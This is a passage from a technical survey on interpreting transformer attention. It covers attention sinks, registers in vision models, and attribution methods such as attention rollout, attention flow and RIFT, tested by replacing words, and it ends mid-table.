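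As a remedy, Shi and colleagues changed how the model builds [CLS] so that it draws on a selected subset of patches. This raised the rate from 43% to 55% and removed the high norms. Their account of why training might favour routes that carry information into the background is broader than Ma and colleagues' account of one such route, [CLS] reading, and both could be right.

### Vision-language models

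A vision-language model passes the patch states from an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. *SinkPruner* (2026) reports that attention peaks in these encoders coincide with high-norm patches in repetitive background. Software that saves computation by keeping only the patches with the most attention could therefore keep background patches instead of those needed to answer the question.

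Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B. The average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and the bright spots disappeared from the language model's attention to the image. In one example, the model was asked about the man closest to the camera, and the cleaner map showed that it attended to the wrong man, which a user could not have seen in the original map.

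Cleaning the encoder won't help if the language model itself creates the bright spots in the attention map. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, compared two InternVL models with the same image encoder but different language models. Patches outside the object in question with at least 100 times an equal share of attention received 2% of the attention to the image in one model and 24% in the other.

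In most of the affected models, the keys of these patches pointed in the same direction as the key of a text position that draws attention regardless of the question. Such a position is the usual form of an attention sink in language models. When Zhang and colleagues edited the patches' keys to remove this similarity, the attention went mostly to that text position rather than to the rest of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended patch was on the object in question in none of the images before the edit and in 47% of them after it. Accuracy changed by at most three points across the four models with this similarity.

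The Gemma-4 models were an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question tokens often can't attend to the text position, and a few image patches take its place. The value vectors at these patches are ordinary in size, so the model copies information from them. Hiding these patches in an attention map would leave out part of the computation.

### Is a cleaner map a more faithful one?

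A map is clean if it has no stray bright spots and faithful if its high scores mark the parts of the image that the output depended on. Object-discovery scores measure how well a map matches a person's idea of where the object is. If a model recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, so it would get a poor object-discovery score.

Registers don't always improve agreement with human outlines. When Jiang and colleagues turned attention maps into outlines of the main object, the average overlap with the human outline was 38.3% for DINOv2-L, 33.9% for the version trained with registers and 38.9% with a test-time register. Ma and colleagues also found less overlap with trained registers in DINOv2-L, but more overlap with them in the largest DINOv2.

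The best evidence on faithfulness comes from Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*. In a model with registers, the attention output at [CLS] has two parts:

$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_i v_i+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}}a_j v_j$$

The usual map shows only the weights in the first sum. Suppose [CLS] puts 0.90 of its attention on the registers, 0.06 on a dog and 0.04 on the rest of the picture. The map would look very good, with 60% of the attention to the image on the dog, even though the dog's patches received only 6% of the total attention. The map doesn't show where the registers got their information, which may well have come from the dog.

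Lappe and Giese measured the parts of the [CLS] output that came from patches and from registers in four sizes of DINOv2. The two smaller models attended mostly to patches, and the two larger ones mostly to registers. When they let [CLS] attend only to patches in the last layer, the smaller models' output arranged images almost exactly as before. The largest model's output changed a great deal, and attending only to registers gave a closer match to the original. For one image with a clean attention map, the part of the output that came from patches was nearly at right angles to the full output (cosine −0.009), though most images were less extreme.

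This also shows that registers in the largest DINOv2 can contain information that the model uses, whereas a constant was enough for the small OpenCLIP model. The smaller components of these registers differ between images, even though the state of the highest-norm register is almost identical for every image (average cosine 0.9989). A few huge components dominate that cosine, but the model scales them down before attention, so the smaller ones can still have an effect.

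Leaving out registers doesn't fully solve the problem. In the largest DINOv2 without them, the final [CLS] state comes mostly from what [CLS] already contained before the last layer, which makes only small corrections. A map of that layer therefore leaves out most of what earlier layers contributed. Lappe and Giese didn't find this in the two smaller sizes, so a last-layer map is more reasonable there.

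A more direct way to test faithfulness is to hide patches in the input and measure how the output changes. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) masked patches one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring patches in one run and the lowest-scoring in another. If the scores are faithful, accuracy should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. On ImageNet, the gap between the two was 0.27 for attention rollout and 0.34 to 0.38 for three other methods. On a simpler two-class task, it was 0.15 for rollout and 0.46 for the best method. Rollout therefore retains some useful information about image patches, but less than other methods do.

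Shi and colleagues ran a comparable test on their similarity scores. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to [CLS], didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking 70% of the patches, starting with the least similar, reduced accuracy by up to 60 points. The similarity map was therefore nearly the reverse of a map of which pixels matter. The background states may well have carried information about the object, but that information didn't come from the background pixels.

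Test-time registers and Zhang and colleagues' edits show that maps can change drastically while a model's accuracy stays almost the same. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the relevant object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy again did not improve. The cleaned maps can still be useful. Giving models a close-up of the most-attended region when they became uncertain raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, though part of that gain may come simply from the closer view.

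Masking patches to test a map usually means covering them with a uniform colour, and high-norm patches tend to appear in uniform areas. Masking an object could therefore give the model new places to store information as well as hiding the object. Replacing the object with something equally detailed would reduce this risk.

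## Attention sinks: positions that draw attention without carrying content

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention whatever the text says. One example is the start token, a marker that comes before the text and is the same in every prompt. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 78% of the attention heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, put an average of at least 0.8 of their attention on this token. The share of heads was 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 46% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

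An attention map of such a model mostly highlights a position that carries no information about the text. Treating that position as meaningful is the opposite of the error in the earlier cases, where a comma or a patch of sky looked empty but carried information. Sinks can also form at punctuation, where a user could make either mistake.

### Why the first token

The softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. If no word matched its query and all scores were equal, the head would copy an average of the whole text. A position can prevent this if it always gets a fairly high score and has a tiny value vector. Suppose the start token is such a position and scores 4, while three words score 0 each. The start token gets a weight of 0.95, and the head copies almost nothing. If one of the words matches the query and scores 8, that word gets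 0.98 and the start token only 0.02.

The first token suits the role of attention sink because every later position can attend to it. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key and value vectors are unusually short. It still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which makes it act like a constant bias.

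In a decoder, the first position also can't collect anything from later words. It can read only itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head $h$. Leaving out normalisation, its attention output is

$$a_0^{\ell}=\sum_h x_0^{\ell-1}W_V^{h}W_O^{h}$$

The feed-forward network also uses only the state at the first position, so that position's state at every layer depends on the first token alone. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) tested this with eight prompts in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* and found that the start token's state was identical across the prompts at every layer they measured in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

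In a causal decoder, a later sink, such as one at position 50, could hold information from any earlier token. In an encoder, a sink at any position could hold information from the whole text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the first token becomes a sink in Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward network adds enormous values to a few dimensions of the token's state. Normalisation then shrinks all the other dimensions, which leaves nearly the same vector whatever the token was. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary's tokens developed these extreme values when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so in other positions.

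However, sinks can form without the extreme values. Sun and colleagues trained a model with a different normalisation that almost eliminated these values, but 42% of its heads still had a strong sink, compared with 46% before. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) also concludes that different architectures form sinks in different ways.

### Attention received and content held

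Ruscio and colleagues compared how much attention each position receives with how much information it carries about the text. They ran 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, split equally among four topics, through Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. For each position and layer, they recorded the average attention from the head that attended to it most, and trained a probe to predict the passage's topic from the hidden state. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

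| Positions | Model and layer | Attention received | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most attention | Qwen, layer 5 | 0.991 | 21.9% |
| Most attention | Qwen, layer 20 | 0.963 | 21.9% |
| Most attention | Qwen, layer 25 | 0.946 | 21.9% |
| Most content | Mistral, layer 22 | 0.0038 | 41.5% |
| Most content | Mistral, layer 25 | 0.0034 | 40.2% |
| Most content | Mistral, layer 30 | 0.0063 | 39.5% |

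The probe could not predict the topic from the Qwen positions, even though they received about 150 to 290 times as much attention as the Mistral ones. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that sinks don't gather content.

The table is weak evidence for this, partly because it compares different models, although the researchers report the same pattern in Llama. The probe is also very coarse, since an accuracy of 21.9% is 14 passages out of 64. If the researchers picked the best of 256 positions in each layer, luck alone could produce a score around 40%. Elsewhere in the paper, the probe scores 34% on Mistral's start token, whose state is the same for every passage and so can't reveal the topic. For first-position sinks, the argument from the decoder's structure is much stronger than the probe.

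They also tested whether the sink depends on the start token or the first position, and concluded that it follows the token. When they moved the start token to position 8, that position received 0.92 of the attention in Llama and 0.94 in Mistral. When they replaced the start token with an uncommon word, position 0 received less than 0.05 in Llama.

But position seems to matter too, since position 0 in Llama still received 0.59 after the start token moved. In Mistral, position 0 received 0.27 in the unaltered text. The paper reports only that it received less than 0.40 in the replacement test, which doesn't show a drop.

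Training may partly explain where attention sinks form. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a start token always in first place, and removing it later eliminated the sink. Models trained without a start token formed a sink at whatever token came first. In Qwen, which doesn't add a start token automatically, position 0 similarly received nearly all the attention of some heads.

### What sink-reading heads pass on

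In Llama and Mistral, a head that attends to the start token copies the same vector from it for every text. Ruscio and colleagues compared the outputs of such heads at position 64 across passages. The average cosine similarity was 0.66 in Llama and 0.49 in Mistral for the 10% of heads that attended most to the start token, and 0.14 and 0.06 for the 10% that attended least. In Qwen, the heads that attended most to the first position were no more consistent than the others, as expected if they copy from a token that changes with the text.

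To test this, they gave Qwen 300 prompts that differed only in the first token. In two layer-5 heads, that token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output. In a third head it explained 17%, and the remaining heads they examined, all in deeper layers, didn't give usable results. The high percentages show that the first token's identity reaches later positions, but the test couldn't measure how much it matters compared with other words because nothing else in the prompts varied.

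If a film review begins with "The", a Qwen attention map that highlights "The" may correctly show which token a head attends to. But the head would probably attend just as strongly to "A" or "This" in that position, and none of these words indicates whether the reviewer liked the film.

### An idle setting for attention heads

The most common explanation is that sinks let a head have almost no effect. For example, Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and almost nothing elsewhere.

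Better evidence comes from models that have another way to switch a head off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after the attention step:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the state at the reading position, and $\sigma$ turns each gate value into a number between 0 and 1. With the gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated models also predicted text slightly better.

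Sun and colleagues found a similar drop in their own 7-billion-parameter models. The share of heads with a strong sink fell from 46% to 6% with one gate per head, and to 4.5% with a gate for every dimension. Gates with fixed values left the share above 40%, and gates that depended only on the token's embedding left it at 31%. Strong sinks became rare only when the gate could respond to the context, which is good evidence that sinks usually let a head turn off depending on the context.

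There is also a mathematical argument that softmax causes attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink to solve a task in which the model has to respond differently at a trigger token. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, can solve the same task without a sink.

### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose a reason why it helps to have so many idle heads. Every layer of attention mixes the states at different positions, and too much mixing could make the states so similar that the model loses information. They derive a limit on how strongly the final state at position $j$ responds to the embedding at position $i$:

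$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{0}}\right\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{routes }i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{\ell}$$

The left side is the same kind of derivative that Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT. On the right side, $C$ is a constant and $\bar\alpha^{\ell}$ is the weight of a route's step in layer $\ell$, summed over the heads and including what a position keeps of its own state. Attention to the start token reduces the weight of all the routes between words.

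Changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B had effects that spread much further through the hidden states when the start token was removed. This fits the proposal, but removing the token may simply break the model. In the same study, removing it from small models trained with a fixed start token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

If the proposal is right, larger models should have more sinks, and in Llama 3.1 they do. But the largest Llama has 16 times as many heads as the smallest, so it may just have more heads that are idle on any given text.

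Evidence is mixed on whether training with longer contexts produces more sinks. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models of about 120 million parameters trained with contexts of 128 tokens, but many in those trained with longer contexts. In Sun and colleagues' much larger models, the share of heads with a strong sink barely changed, from 42% with a maximum context of 256 tokens to 46% with 4,096. It fell to 13% when they trained the model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, and to 1% with at least 2,048. If sinks mainly prevented too much mixing in long texts, they should have remained common in the models trained only on long-context predictions. Sun and colleagues think that sinks instead let heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

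### Tags for groups of tokens

Neither explanation accounts well for a second sink later in the text, since one idle position should be enough. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) suggests that later sinks label groups of tokens. Tokens that attend to the same sink receive the same vector from it, which later layers can use to treat them as a group.

Their example is a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. Given "5, 1, separator, 2, 4", it should output 3. In the first layer, the 2 and the 4 attend almost entirely to the separator and receive its tag, while their own values stay in the running state. The 5 and the 1 can't attend to the separator because it comes later. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to the tagged numbers and averages them. The researchers say the task requires this mechanism, but their theorem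 shows only that a model with suitable weights can solve it this way.

In Phi-3 Medium, one layer-3 head has two sinks, and its outputs formed clusters according to which sink each token had attended to. Similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. This shows that information about which sink a token attended to persists, but not that the model uses it. Among several methods of compressing the model, the one that preserved the sinks kept more of the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but the methods differed in other ways too.

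The separator in the averaging task holds none of the numbers, but moving it changes the answer, so an attribution that ignored it would miss something the output depends on. Zhang, Khan and Papyan think the earlier explanations are right for the first token and that theirs applies to later sinks.

Even a sink at the first token can affect the output. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that disrupting attention to the first token impaired models' recall across the entire sequence, while disrupting attention to another position had only a local effect. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the sink's value vector consistently points against those of content tokens, so attending to it subtracts a little from what the head copies.

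### Sinks at punctuation and other later positions

Full stops and line breaks can become sinks much as the first token does. Sun and colleagues found that many early heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, whatever came before. The token is then almost as isolated as if it stood first, and the same feed-forward network gives it the same extreme values. In Llama 2 7B, the states of different sink tokens pointed in almost the same direction after this step. A full stop that becomes a sink this way probably carries little information about its sentence to later positions. The commas in Pythia-2.8b, by contrast, carried sentiment.

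Some tokens become attention sinks only partway through the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, studied long reasoning texts in DeepSeek-14B. Tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 behaved normally up to layer 22, where a feed-forward network turned their states towards the start token's direction. Such sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers and mostly formed at tokens with little meaning. They also appeared in several Qwen models but not in every family tested. Such a position could carry content in layer 15 and act as a sink in layer 25, so a list of sinks from one layer may be wrong for another. Wong and colleagues did not test how these sinks affect the output.

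High attention to a delimiter doesn't show whether it carries content. *Think in Sentences* (2026) describes models given an extra marker after each sentence. The markers drew much more attention than ordinary full stops and line breaks, and the paper interprets them as signposts that help organise the text. Each marker might hold a summary of the sentence before it, a tag, or nothing specific to the text. Replacing a marker's state with one patched in from a different sentence would help distinguish these possibilities.

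The same uncertainty applies to *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), which found sinks at language tags and punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200 and recommends removing these tokens before analysing the attention weights. Every position in the model's encoder can attend to the whole sentence, so even a tag at the beginning could hold content. Diffusion language models also typically attend in both directions. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that their sinks can move during generation and often appear at punctuation.

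### Models built without sinks

Designers can also let heads put unused attention somewhere other than a token by adding one extra score to the softmax. This score has no value vector, so attention that goes to it copies nothing. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that this reduced attention on the first token to 0.5% in a model with 124 million parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has the same feature and puts 34% to 48% of its attention there, so an attention map that shows only the tokens accounts for 52% to 66% of the attention.

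In gated models, a head might put 0.9 of its attention on one word while its gate is almost closed, so the attention map would show a sharp focus that contributes almost nothing. Multiplying the head's output by the gate before scoring it would correct this. Gates also don't always remove sinks, since two other kinds of gate in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* left the first-token sink in place. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence for Qiu and colleagues' gate covers models with up to 15 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

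### Correcting an attribution

The simplest correction is to leave the start token out of the map. In a decoder this removes no information about the text, because the start token's state can't contain any. If the model has no start token, the first position holds the first word, so leaving it out could remove a real source.

Attention maps that leave out the sink work best when the remaining weights are not rescaled. Rescaling would make a head that puts nearly all its attention on the sink appear to attend strongly to the text. It causes the same problem in maps that leave out DINOv2's registers.

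Attention rollout needs the correction before it multiplies the maps. Suppose every position puts 0.8 of its attention on the start token in each layer, and rollout gives equal weight to attention and the running state. Each layer then moves 40% of the credit still on other tokens to the start token, where it stays because the start token attends only to itself. After ten layers, rollout would give the start token 99.4% of the credit.

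The sink isn't always the first token. In Zhang and colleagues' study of vision-language models, the main text sink in InternVL3-8B was a line break in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's input. Dropping only the first token would miss it. Dropping this line break as well is safe because it comes before the image and the question, so it can't hold information from them.

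Kobayashi and colleagues weight attention by the length of the value vectors, which doesn't require a list of sinks. In four of Zhang and colleagues' models, image sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, so value weighting would correct most of the error. It would also keep the sinks in Gemma-4, which have values of ordinary size and which the model does use. But it measures only how much a head copies, so a sink that passes on the same long vector for every text would still get a high score.

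Attribution by deletion can also go wrong at a sink. If a model depends on the start token, deleting that token could damage the output so badly that it gets the highest score. Keeping the start token and replacing only words in the text avoids this.

Dropping all punctuation is riskier because it would have hidden the commas that carried about a quarter of the sentiment effect in Pythia-2.8b on film reviews, and the line break that carried the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. A state that is nearly the same in every text suggests a sink, but the registers in the largest DINOv2 model show that small differences can still matter. A better test is to patch in the punctuation mark's state from a text with different words before it. If the output changes in line with those words, the mark carries content and should stay in the attribution.

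## Finding the answer word in a prompt: attribution scores tested by replacing words

When asked what animal onlookers claimed was piloting a boat, Qwen3-1.7B answers "monkey", a word it copies from a Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt. In *RIFT* (2026), Jin, Dong and Li replaced 12 words of the paragraph one at a time, and replacing "monkey" changed the model's confidence in its answer the most. Attention flow, a method that traces information through the network back to the input words, ranked the 12 words in the order they appeared.

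Attention flow and the related attention rollout try to follow information as it moves between positions. Both did well in a small encoder, but in the decoders that Jin and colleagues tested, they mostly measured how early a word came. A score that follows only the best route from each word did much better. In nearly every prompt, though, that route went straight from the answer word to the position where the model gives its answer. When a model only has to find a word and copy it, it seems to read the word mostly at the word's own position.

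### Attention rollout and attention flow

Both methods treat the network as a graph, with one node for each position after each layer. An edge connects two nodes if the later one can read the earlier one. Abnar and Zuidema set the weights of these edges to

$$A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I$$

where $W_\ell$ is the attention map of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the running state that each position keeps. The equal split between the two is an assumption, not a measurement.

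Attention rollout multiplies these matrices:

$$\tilde A=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The row of $\tilde A$ for the answer position gives each input word's share. To get a word's share, we multiply the weights along each route from the word to that position, then add up the products for all routes. In the earlier two-layer example, the same multiplication moved most of the comma's credit back to "loves".

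Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A word's score is the largest amount that could flow from it to the answer position:

$$\mathrm{Flow}(s)=\max_f\sum_j f_{s\to j}\qquad\text{with}\qquad 0\le f_e\le c_e$$

Here $f_e$ is the flow through edge $e$, $c_e$ is the capacity of that edge, and the sum covers the edges that leave word $s$. The flow into each intermediate node must equal the flow out of it. If the only route has weights of 0.5 and 0.4, rollout gives the word a score of 0.2, while flow gives it 0.4, the smaller of the two capacities.

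Abnar and Zuidema tested an encoder that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. In its last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out words, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow scored hardly better there than raw attention did in the first layer. In a BERT-like model trained to classify sentiment, all three methods correlated weakly with gradients (0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow).

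They also warned that both methods would favour the first tokens in a decoder, and recommended correcting for how much of the text each position can read. Later work has changed the capacities instead. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), for example, keeps the maximum-flow calculation but replaces raw attention with values from an "information tensor".

### Measuring each word's effect

Jin and colleagues used three Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In three synthetic tasks, the answer was always a single letter:

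- In single-hop lookup, the model reads records like "river: M" and must give the letter that belongs to one key.
- In two-hop lookup, the key leads to another word, and that word leads to the letter.
- In first-value recall, every key appears twice with different letters, and the model must give the first.

The fourth task used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset. Each answer was a single word that occurred once in the paragraph, and the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly.

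The researchers chose 12 words in each prompt, including those that held the evidence. They replaced each word with another of the same kind, such as replacing "M" with another letter, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They tested each word twice, with different random replacements, and averaged the sizes of the two changes. Because they replaced words in the input, these changes measure sources rather than carriers.

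Single replacements are noisy. The two rankings of the 12 words had an average correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the set of prompts. This correlation is a useful reference point, since a score that predicts the results of one replacement as well as the other replacement does is a good substitute for the experiment.

The researchers first expected a different score to work, but switched after trying both on exploratory prompts. Because a choice made that way could easily be luck, they fixed the code, the sample sizes and a rule for success before each round of testing on new prompts. The new score had to beat rollout, flow and token distance, which ranks nearer words higher, on every set of 64 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. There were nine sets, or 576 prompts.

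### The path of least resistance

The new score, RIFT, uses the same graph as rollout but treats the edges as electrical wires. An edge of weight $c$ has a resistance of $1/c$, and the resistance of a route is the sum of the resistances along it. A word's score is one divided by the resistance of its best route to the answer position:

$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s)=\left(\min_{\text{routes from }s}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{c_\ell}\right)^{-1}$$

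A single weak link is enough to spoil a route, since an edge of weight 0.01 adds 100 to its resistance.

A word's RIFT score can come from an indirect route through another token. Suppose a network has three layers, and staying at the same position adds 1.25 to a route's length per layer. The answer position reads a word directly in layer 3 through an edge of weight 0.1, which has length 10, so the direct route has length 12.5. A comma also reads the word in layer 1 (weight 0.2, length 5), and the answer position reads the comma in layer 3 (weight 0.25, length 4). With layer 2 spent at the comma, this route has length 10.25. RIFT uses this shorter route and gives the word, not the comma, a score of about 0.098.

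The algorithm finds the best routes for all words at once by working backwards. Let $B_\ell(j)$ be the lowest resistance from position $j$ after layer $\ell$ to the answer position after the last layer. After the last layer, $B_L$ is zero at the answer position and infinite everywhere else. For each earlier layer, the algorithm computes

$$B_{\ell-1}(j)=\min_{i\ge j}\left[\frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)}+B_\ell(i)\right]$$

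where $c_\ell(i,j)$ is the weight with which position $i$ reads position $j$. When it reaches the input, the score of word $s$ is $1/B_0(s)$. If it also records which $i$ gave each minimum, it can return the route itself.

On the SQuAD prompts, this typically took 1.3 milliseconds on one processor thread. Replacing every token took 4.4 seconds per prompt with Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds with Llama on a graphics card. Attention flow took about 73 seconds with the researchers' own solver, longer than the token replacement it was meant to approximate.

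### How well the scores predicted replacements

RIFT's average rank correlation with the replacement effects was 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the set. It scored higher in all 27 planned comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.88. It predicted the effect of one replacement 77% to 96% as well as the effect of the other replacement did. The table shows the average correlations by task, and the "Second replacement" column shows the agreement between the two replacements.

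| Task | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Token distance | Second replacement | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop lookup | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.62 | 283 |
| Two-hop lookup | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 34 |
| First-value recall | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 131 |
| SQuAD | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 128 |

Token distance did well on two-hop lookup only because those prompts put the relevant records right before the question. On SQuAD, RIFT ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts, 64 for each of the two models. Each of the other three scores ranked it first in at most 13 of the 64 prompts for either model.

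RIFT is good at separating the evidence from the other words, and much of its correlation comes from this. On the synthetic prompts, simply marking the words in the relevant records gave a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. RIFT was much less reliable at ranking the remaining words, whose effects were small and noisy, with a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.33. It did better on SQuAD, where it beat a similar marker (0.68 against 0.61 for Qwen3, and 0.67 against 0.60 for Llama). The prompts were short, at most 307 tokens, and the largest model was far smaller than current frontier models.

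### Why adding up all routes favours early words

In a decoder, a route can stay at a position or move to a later one, but it can never go back. From the token just before the answer position, a route has to move exactly once, in any of the layers, so a model with 28 layers has 28 such routes. From a token $d$ positions back, the number of routes through $L$ layers is

$$N=\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$$

For a token 100 positions back in the same model, the number of routes $N$ is about $3\times10^{27}$. If every edge had the same weight $c$, rollout would give each word a score of $c^L N$, and the earliest word would always score highest by a huge margin. RIFT would give every word the same score, $c/L$, because it counts only one route.

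Real attention weights are far from equal, but flow has another problem even with unequal weights. Flow from a word can reach the answer position only through that word's position or a later one, so later words have a lower maximum flow. Suppose the last layer's edges into the answer position have capacities of 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.65, in the order of the text. The flow is then at most 1.00 from the first word (the sum of all four), 0.75 from the second, 0.70 from the third and 0.65 from the answer position itself.

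In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flows exactly equaled these limits. Flow must then rank the words in the order they appear, regardless of the text's content, and it did so in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts. The bias was weaker in Llama, where flow's correlation with a word's nearness to the answer ranged from −0.67 to −0.55. Encoders don't have this problem, because information from any word can reach the answer position through every other position, so the limit is the same for every word.

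Rollout becomes biased more gradually. When Jin and colleagues used only the first two layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, rollout gave higher scores to recent words (a correlation of 0.59 with nearness). With all 28 layers, it gave higher scores to early ones (−0.66). Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that if positions don't keep any of their own state, the first token's share of the rollout score in a decoder approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

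Real models do keep that state. In *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer's attention adds relative to the existing state, and used these measurements in place of the equal split. The credit then formed a U shape, with more at early and late positions than in the middle, instead of collapsing onto the first token. This prediction doesn't use the content of any text, but its rank correlation with the average gradient at each position was 0.91 in BLOOM-176B and 0.88 in MPT-7B.

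This need not contradict the poor results for rollout, because the two studies measured different things. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts, which removes the effect of what any particular word means. In the replacement experiments, the relevant words could be almost anywhere, and a word's effect had little to do with its position. Rollout may therefore be a fair guide to which positions matter on average but a poor guide to which word mattered in one prompt.

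*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) also compared rollout with interventions, and Jin and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.5. But the interventions patched what each position passes to the answer position, which includes information from other words. The comparison therefore tests how well rollout finds carriers, although rollout is supposed to find sources.

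Jin and colleagues tested the standard versions of rollout and flow, without the correction for decoders that Abnar and Zuidema recommended. The corrected versions might do better.

### The answer word usually moves only once

In 94% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the set, the best route for the word that contains the answer was a single jump. The route stayed at the word's own position up to some layer, then went directly to the answer position and stayed there. In 87% of the Qwen3 prompts on the synthetic tasks, the jump was at layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models or layer 25 of 36 in the larger one.

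If the model uses this route, labelling the answer word's hidden state with its own token is correct for most of the network, and an attention map from the right layer would also highlight the answer word. Mislabelling may therefore be uncommon for the answer word in simple retrieval, which is much of what people use attribution for.

The route alone is weak evidence, because RIFT's penalties favour single jumps. Staying in place adds a penalty of between 1 and 2 per layer, while a jump adds at least 2 and usually much more, since averaging over heads makes most weights small. A route through a comma needs two jumps. Jin and colleagues also didn't check the jump layers by intervening on the model.

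Other results point the same way. One score uses only the strongest attention weight from the answer position to a word, in any layer, and ignores indirect paths. Its correlation with the replacement effects was only 0.03 to 0.20 below RIFT's. On SQuAD, its correlation was about 0.57 for Qwen3 and 0.60 for Llama, compared with 0.28 and 0.37 for rollout, which traces every indirect path. Oh and Demberg's patching experiments on Gemma provide causal evidence for a similar direct route, since the effect of "sock" stayed at the word's own position until the later layers and then appeared at the colon.

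Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested another score that uses only direct connections. For each layer, it takes the strongest attention from any head at the current position to a word, then multiplies these values across layers. A small constant keeps one layer with low attention from reducing a word's score to almost zero. Using Llama 3.1-8B on 350 SQuAD questions, they measured how well each method ranked the words of the answer above the rest, where 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.60, compared with 0.15 for rollout and 0.11 for a random ranking.

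All of this concerns the answer word itself, but to pick "M" out of a list of letters, the model also needs the information that this letter belongs to "river". It could store "river" at the position of "M", much as GPT-2 Small stores at "went" that the previous word was "John". The state at "M" would then hold information about two words, even though the letter itself moved only once.

### When tracing the mixture helps

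Earlier evidence from GPT-2 shows that tracing moved information back to the input words can improve attribution in a decoder. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) began with direct logit attribution, split by position as in Chughtai and colleagues' study of factual recall. They then divided each position's credit among the input words, in proportion to how much each word contributed to the hidden state at that position. If two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit, and a word contributes half of the first hidden state and a quarter of the second, the word gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. They estimated the proportions with a form of rollout that accounts for the vectors a layer copies as well as the attention weights.

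They compared both versions with gradient and deletion methods on sentences where grammar or the task indicates which word should decide the answer. A method scores 1 if it ranks that word first, ½ if it ranks it second, and so on. The table gives averages for GPT-2 XL on three of the 14 test sets.

| Method | Nearby determiner (2 tokens back) | Distant subject of a verb (16 tokens) | Name to copy (15 tokens) |
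|---|---|---|---|
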